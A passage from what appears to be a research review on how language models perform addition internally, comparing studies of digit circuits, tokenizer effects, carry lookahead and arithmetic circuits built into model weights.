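| Two paths | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 | Changing a last-digit feature changes the last digit of the output |

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3 8B that responds to even sums. It belongs to their units circuit, implements one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and follows a wave with period 2. Among the neurons with the highest Fisher scores, the type of rule usually matched the circuit. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 900 and 999 was in the hundreds circuit. Baeumel and colleagues describe this comparison as small and exploratory.

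*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides stronger evidence for a connection. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum on a circle with one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A single neuron can therefore appear to implement a simple rule while its cluster does part of what the Clock algorithm requires.

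When asked which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues inserted part of the hidden state from such questions into unrelated addition problems. The model then gave the expected number, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

They could also change the answers to calendar questions by moving the hidden state along circles they had found in ordinary addition, but they had to scale the circles up tenfold. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, acknowledges that the need for scaling makes the account incomplete.

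The accounts conflict on whether the model handles each digit separately. A rule for results between 150 and 180 spans several tens digits, and so does an estimate that a sum is near 92. A wave with period 100 depends on both the tens and the units. Independent digit circuits alone would not require these signals. Yan's finding that the code for one digit depends on the next also counts against full independence. The digit-circuit account is therefore probably a simplification of a system that also tracks the approximate size of the sum.

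Estimates of the share of neurons involved (60.3%, 1.5% and 0.2%) differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Baeumel and colleagues included every neuron that varied enough with a digit, while Nikankin and colleagues kept those with the largest effect on the answer. Feucht and colleagues looked in one layer for neurons that several tasks share. Repeating the digit swaps with only the 200 most influential neurons in each layer would show how many of the larger set are necessary.

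It is less clear whether the model has one general algorithm or many rules. *All for One* (2025) identifies a single set of components that adds two or three numbers, whether the problem is written in symbols or in simple phrases, and contrasts this finding with the heuristics account. But the paper mainly traces how information reaches the last token, and the neurons there could still apply many rules to that information.

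A circuit can score highly on a task and still combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for one circuit using a mixture of addition problems and an unrelated task about objects in boxes. On addition, this circuit reproduced the model's behavior just as well as a circuit found from addition problems alone (both scored 0.92).

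### What the experiments owe to the tokenizer

These experiments depend on each operand and answer being a single token. Researchers can then replace a whole number by changing the hidden state at one position. Kantamneni and Tegmark could fit a helix to the number 47 because the model represents it at its own token. In a model with single-digit tokens, the hidden state at the 4 could not contain the complete number because the 7 comes after it.

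Single-token answers also make the effect of an intervention easy to measure. Baeumel and colleagues could compare the probabilities of 578, 579 and the other six combinations directly because all eight are candidates for the same output token. For the same reason, Nikankin and colleagues could list the numbers that a neuron promotes. If the model wrote digits separately, a neuron active before the first output token could promote 5 but not 578, because 578 would not be a token.

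The model produces no output between reading the problem and giving the answer, so it makes sense to look for parallel circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits.

Researchers often choose models and problems so that each answer is a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark limited their study to single-token numbers "for simplicity". They used operands below 100 to keep every sum within the single-token range, which ends at 361 for GPT-J and 557 for Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues also required operands and results to be single tokens. Yan cites Llama 3's tokenizer to justify reading only one output token.

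In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) chose Llama 3 8B and two Llama 3.2 models because every number from 0 to 999 is one token, which avoids the complications of multi-token numbers. They found that equations, Python code and word problems share a core of important neurons. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. This supports the idea that the rules are general, but only for models with the same kind of number vocabulary.

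Rai and colleagues also required single-token operands and results, following earlier work. They studied GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but reported arithmetic results only for Llama. They give low accuracy, not tokenization, as their reason for leaving out some combinations of model and task. But Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so even their example 10 + 50 = 60 would not have met the single-token requirement.

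Baeumel and colleagues focused on multi-digit tokens for a different reason. If a model receives 347 as one token and still processes its digits separately, the tokenizer can't have imposed that separation. Llama 3 is therefore a good model for studying digit circuits, but we can't conclude from it that other models combine digits in the same way. Baeumel and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens, and concluded that digit circuits exist under both kinds of tokenizer. Nikankin and colleagues, however, warned that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions. Kantamneni and Tegmark expected such models to need additional algorithms to combine the digits.

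The single-token requirement also excludes sums of 1,000 or more, which take Llama 3 at least two tokens to write. As a result, none of the Llama experiments on written sums tested how the model carries between output tokens or regroups misaligned chunks. GPT-3.5, which also uses three-digit chunks, made most of its addition errors at these steps. The circuits described here explain how a model adds within a chunk, where it rarely makes errors.

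## Whether circuit findings hold for models that write one digit at a time

To begin the answer to 347 + 231, a model with single-digit tokens only has to add 3 and 2 and check for a carry from the tens. Llama 3 has to compute all three digits at once. Parallel circuits for units, tens and hundreds, like those in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, would be of little use to a single-digit model at that point, because two of the three would compute digits it isn't writing yet.

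On later passes, a single-digit model also receives the digits it has already written as input. When it writes the 7, its input includes the 5. It could handle each place value at a different token position and could use the same neurons for each place.

### Gemma 2 at the first answer digit

In an appendix to *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for digit circuits in Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens. They used the same carry-free problems and Fisher scores as for Llama 3. Information about the operands reaches the last token of the prompt at layer 28, so they searched from that layer on.

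The hundreds circuit included 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons per layer on average and continued to the final layer. The tens circuit was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank sharply. No neuron qualified for a units circuit even at the lowest threshold tested, a Fisher score of 0.4, so the units digits explained less than 29% of each neuron's variance. Weaker signals about the units could still be present.

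Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the large circuit predicts the digit the model is about to write, and that the brief one may determine whether a carry affects that digit. This is plausible, but it can't be tested on problems without carries. The neurons they found must distinguish between pairs that don't carry, such as 1 + 2 and 4 + 3. These neurons may track how close the sum is to 10, or they may reflect operand digits that attention brought to this position but later layers ignore.

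Baeumel and colleagues also replaced the activations of Gemma's hundreds neurons with those from another problem. This raised the probability of the other problem's hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points, depending on the threshold and the operation. In Llama 3, such a swap tested whether the tens and units stayed the same. Gemma's output token contains no tens or units, and the swap replaces most of the MLP, so the result is weak evidence of how specialized the neurons are. The researchers themselves call the test "somewhat trivial".

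The paper's abstract nevertheless states that digit-position circuits exist independently of tokenization. The Gemma results show only that, at the first answer digit, most neurons respond to the hundreds digits and, for a few layers, many respond to the tens digits. They don't show a circuit for every digit position or circuits that work in parallel, which are the main claims about Llama 3.

The missing test is to intervene while the model writes the tens and units digits. Researchers could give Gemma the text "347 + 231 = 5" and, at the 5, replace the neuron activations with those recorded just before Gemma writes the 9 in 612 + 324 = 936. This would also show whether Gemma has separate neurons for each place value or one set that handles whichever digit comes next. If one set handles every digit, Gemma should write 9 instead of 7, giving 598 rather than 578. If each place has its own neurons,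 the swap should usually fail. The hundreds and tens circuits almost certainly share some neurons. If the tens circuit, like the hundreds circuit, took up at least 70% of a layer, the two would share at least 40% of that layer's neurons.

### How far ahead a model looks

A single-digit model can postpone the lower digits of the answer, but it can't postpone the carry. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 and not 3 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry that passes through the tens. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that models estimate the carry from the next column alone. If t is the sum of the operands' digits in that column and m is the largest carry that could enter it, their rule is:

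```
estimated carry = floor(t / 10) or floor((t + m) / 10), chosen at random
```

For two operands, m is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so both options give a carry of 1. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the options give carries of 0 and 1, and the rule is right half the time.

Baeumel and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and the original Gemma 7B, which use single-digit tokens, and Llama 3 8B. Just before Mistral and Gemma wrote the first digit, linear probes identified the sum's units digit less than 24% of the time. The researchers concluded from this that the models do not use the units at this stage.

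The units affect the first digit only by carrying, but the probes looked for the units digit itself, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If a model represented the carry perfectly and nothing else about the units, the best guess for the units digit would be 0 after a carry and 9 otherwise. For random operands, these guesses would be right 19% of the time. A model could therefore have complete information about the carry even when probe accuracy is below 24%.

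The models' errors are more informative. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 problems that differ in how the carry arises. The table gives the accuracy of the first digit:

| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units | Example | Rule | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Less than 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
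| More than 9 | No | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma made nearly all their errors where the rule predicts them. When they got the first digit right, they almost always got the rest right too. The rule also predicts this, because computing the tens digit never requires looking ahead past the units digits.

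But both models did much better than the rule when the tens digits added up to 9. A tendency to favor one answer can't explain this. A model with no information about the units might usually carry in these cases, but it would lose on the fifth set whatever it gained on the fourth, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%. Both models therefore get some information about the units and use it unreliably. This fits Wen and colleagues' account, in which a model makes a noisy estimate of everything to the right of a column, at least as well as it fits a strict one-digit limit.

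The overall accuracy figures match the rule less closely than they appear to. Baeumel and colleagues treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, which gives a predicted accuracy of 97.4% for the first digit. Gemma scored 97.1% without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. But two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, not one in 19, so the correct prediction is 95%. Baeumel and colleagues describe the rule in the published version's abstract as an upper bound on performance, regardless of tokenization and model size, but three of these four scores exceed the corrected bound.

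Baeumel and colleagues also use the rule to explain why models do badly on sums of many numbers. With four operands, the units digits can produce a carry as large as 3, so the carry into the hundreds is uncertain whenever the sum of the tens digits ends in 7, 8 or 9. When the prompt included an example, accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts. However, choosing at random between the possible carries makes poor use of one digit of lookahead. If the tens digits add up to 17, only a carry of 3 from the units changes the carry into the hundreds, and four random units digits produce a 3 about 2% of the time. A model that used only the tens digits but always chose the more likely carry would get about 95% of hundreds digits right, compared with the 87.8% that Baeumel and colleagues predict.

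Limited lookahead can't be the main problem in these longer sums. Without an example in the prompt, Mistral got the units digit right in 64% of four-number sums and Gemma in 58%. No carry enters the units digit, so the models were failing at something simpler than predicting carries.

Llama 3 made almost no errors on the five sets because it writes each of these sums as one token. To make it carry between output tokens, Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit problems such as 231234 + 124514 = 355748, which Llama 3 writes as two tokens, 355|748. The model did well when the hundreds digits produced a carry themselves, but accuracy on the last digit of the first token fell sharply when they added up to 9 and the carry came from the tens, as in 111382 + 111634 = 223016.

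Llama 3 therefore seems to look ahead one digit rather than one token, even though it receives 382 and 634 as single tokens. If so, it loses most of the advantage that three-digit chunks should give it, because the carry is uncertain in 10% of random sums instead of 0.1%. However, the experiment lacks a control set of problems in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 without a carry from the lower digits. A model that never carries when the hundreds digits add up to 9 would also fail the test, and only the control set could distinguish it from a model that makes a noisy estimate.

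### Small models trained on single digits

Models trained only on addition show whether single-digit tokens cause a short lookahead. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzes a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. The model computes each answer digit in the forward pass that outputs it. Erasing everything it had computed before the equals sign didn't make its answers worse, so nothing it computes while reading the operands is needed for the answer.

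For a digit in the middle of the answer, the three heads attend to three neighboring columns. One head adds the two digits in the answer digit's own column. Another determines whether the column to the right adds up to 9, produces a carry or does neither. The third checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry. The MLP then maps the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations to an answer digit, although Quirke and Barez did not confirm this step experimentally. Because the model looks only two columns to the right, it fails when a carry has to travel further, as in 445 + 555 = 1000.

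Adding a second layer solved the problem, but adding more heads to the single layer did not. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small models on addition, subtraction or both, and made rare cases such as long chains of carries much more common in the training data. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. The successful models can add 5555555555 and 4444444448, where a carry from the units passes through every other column.

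The models classify each column as carrying, not carrying, or uncertain, which means its digits add up to 9. An uncertain column takes the state of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the units carry and the tens and hundreds are both uncertain, so the carry passes through both and the answer starts with 1. The models determine each column's state early, but the final carry becomes readable only around the point where the answer requires it.

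An automated search found components for all the required steps in each of the 27 accurate models that add. Such a search can produce matches by chance, so Quirke and colleagues also tested whether the components were sufficient. In a five-digit model, they kept the 48 of 152 components they had identified and set the others to their average activation. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 randomly chosen components instead. In a stricter version of the test, they replaced the other components' activations with those from different problems, and the model retained 62% of its accuracy.

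Single-digit tokens therefore don't limit a model to looking one digit ahead. Mistral and Gemma have far more layers than these small models, so a lack of depth is unlikely to be what limits them. Long chains of carries are rare in ordinary text, which may be why they didn't learn to look further ahead. Quirke and colleagues don't claim that large language models add the way their small models do.

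### Searching across positions

In a single-digit model, a circuit can also sit at a token position that researchers used to Llama 3 wouldn't check. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) searched for a numeric variable in Alpaca 7B, a chat model based on the first Llama, which uses one token per digit. They told the model to answer yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, then gave it a price.

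Their method, Boundless DAS, learns a rotation of the hidden state and selects a group of the rotated dimensions that may encode the variable. It then performs an interchange intervention on only those dimensions. If the dimensions encode the variable, the model's answer should change as an explicit algorithm predicts. Wu and colleagues applied the method at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt.

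The best candidates were yes-or-no variables, such as whether the price was above the lower limit. Intervening on these at the best layers and token positions produced the predicted answer at least 85% of the time, which matches the model's accuracy on the task. For an algorithm based on the midpoint between the two limits, the figure peaked at about 72%. High scores appeared in two separate regions of layers and token positions, and scores elsewhere were very low, so a search restricted to one layer or position could have missed the variable. Because the task involves comparing numbers, it provides no evidence about digit circuits for addition.

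### Building arithmetic for a particular tokenizer

Engineers who add arithmetic to an existing model must decide how its tokens map to digits, so their designs show which parts depend on the tokenizer. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) inserts a calculator after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One trained module reads the operands from the hidden states and passes their digits to the calculator, and another feeds the result back into the model. The model with the calculator solved 99% of a set of arithmetic problems, including multiplication, with numbers of up to five digits. The same model, fine-tuned with an equal number of added parameters but no calculator, solved 70%.

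The first module stores each number in ten slots. The obvious layout puts the units digit in the last slot, so that every slot has a fixed place value. In many runs, this version never learned the task or did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. What worked was to put the first digit in the first slot and mark unused slots at the end:

```
number       tokens        units in last slot   first digit in first slot
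123456789    123|456|789   0123456789           123456789*
12345678     123|456|78    0012345678           12345678**
```

Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so the second token always starts with the fourth digit. The second layout always puts that digit in the fourth slot, while the first puts it in the fifth slot for a nine-digit number and the sixth for an eight-digit one. Dietz and Klakow expect other tokenizers to need other layouts, but they didn't build a version for a different model. The first layout, which failed here, would be the natural choice for a tokenizer that groups digits from the right.

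Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, wrote complete arithmetic circuits into the weights of two models without any training. IBM's Granite 4.2 3B has tokens of one to three digits, and Qwen 3.5 4B has single-digit tokens. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the circuits calculated 99.2% of the answers correctly in Granite and all of them in Qwen.

The same compiler, a program that turns a description of the calculation into weights, can produce the arithmetic for both models, but the input and output stages differ. A number of up to six digits can be split into pieces of one to three digits in 51 ways, and Granite's circuit handles all of them, while Qwen's only has to read one digit per token. To write the answer, Granite needs a stage that assembles the digits into groups of three and chooses among 1,110 number tokens. Some other differences come from the models' architectures,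 since Qwen mostly uses a different kind of layer to move information between tokens.

An earlier version of the Granite circuit wrote its answers one digit at a time. Its arithmetic was at least as accurate, but Granite's score on 60 word problems from GSM8K fell from 68.3% to 36.7%. The model failed on 19 problems it had previously solved, and in 18 of them the circuit had calculated correctly. Granite misread the unfamiliar single digits in its own output, for example as parts of a decimal number. When Sah switched to grouped answers, the score recovered to 70%. A circuit that gives the right digits can still lower a model's score if it writes them in tokens the model doesn't normally use.

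These additions show that a general arithmetic procedure can be reused across tokenizers, though not the parts that read and write tokens. Because the additions are artificial, they don't show what models learn on their own.

### Four levels at which a finding might transfer

Whether a circuit finding holds for models that write one digit at a time depends on how specific the finding is. It can describe the type of representation a model uses, how the model separates digits, how it divides work across forward passes, or which components and positions it uses.

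Similar types of representation appear under both kinds of tokenizer. Levy and Geva could read digits from angles about equally well in Llama 3 and Mistral. They tested whether Llama 3 uses these angles but did not test this in Mistral, so the evidence for Mistral is weaker. Wave patterns across a thousand number embeddings can't take the same form in a model with only ten such embeddings.

Interventions support the separation of digits under both tokenizers, but at different stages of the calculation. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, swapping neurons often changed a single digit of the answer, while in Mistral, Zhu and colleagues intervened on a single digit of an operand. The Mistral result is less surprising because the tokenizer already separates the digits. No experiment has shown that a pretrained single-digit model uses different neurons to produce the units, tens and hundreds of its answer.

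Models that write one digit at a time divide the work differently from Llama 3. Llama 3 computes three digits at the equals sign, while Gemma 2 has no detectable units circuit there. The timing also varies among single-digit models. The one-layer model does no useful computation before the equals sign, but the deeper ones start computing carries while processing the second operand. Distant carries cause trouble under both kinds of tokenizer. In a single-digit model, the trouble can affect any answer digit except the last two, but in Llama 3 it appears only at the boundaries between output tokens.

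There is no evidence that particular components or positions transfer between models, and some evidence that they don't, even when the models share a tokenizer. The small models of Quirke and colleagues carry out the same steps with different attention heads and have different numbers of backup components. Even within Llama 3 8B, the circuits for addition and subtraction share on average only 9% to 20% of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer for each digit position. The equals sign is the right place to intervene in Llama 3 because the model computes the whole answer there. In a model that writes one digit at a time, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment at each digit of the answer.
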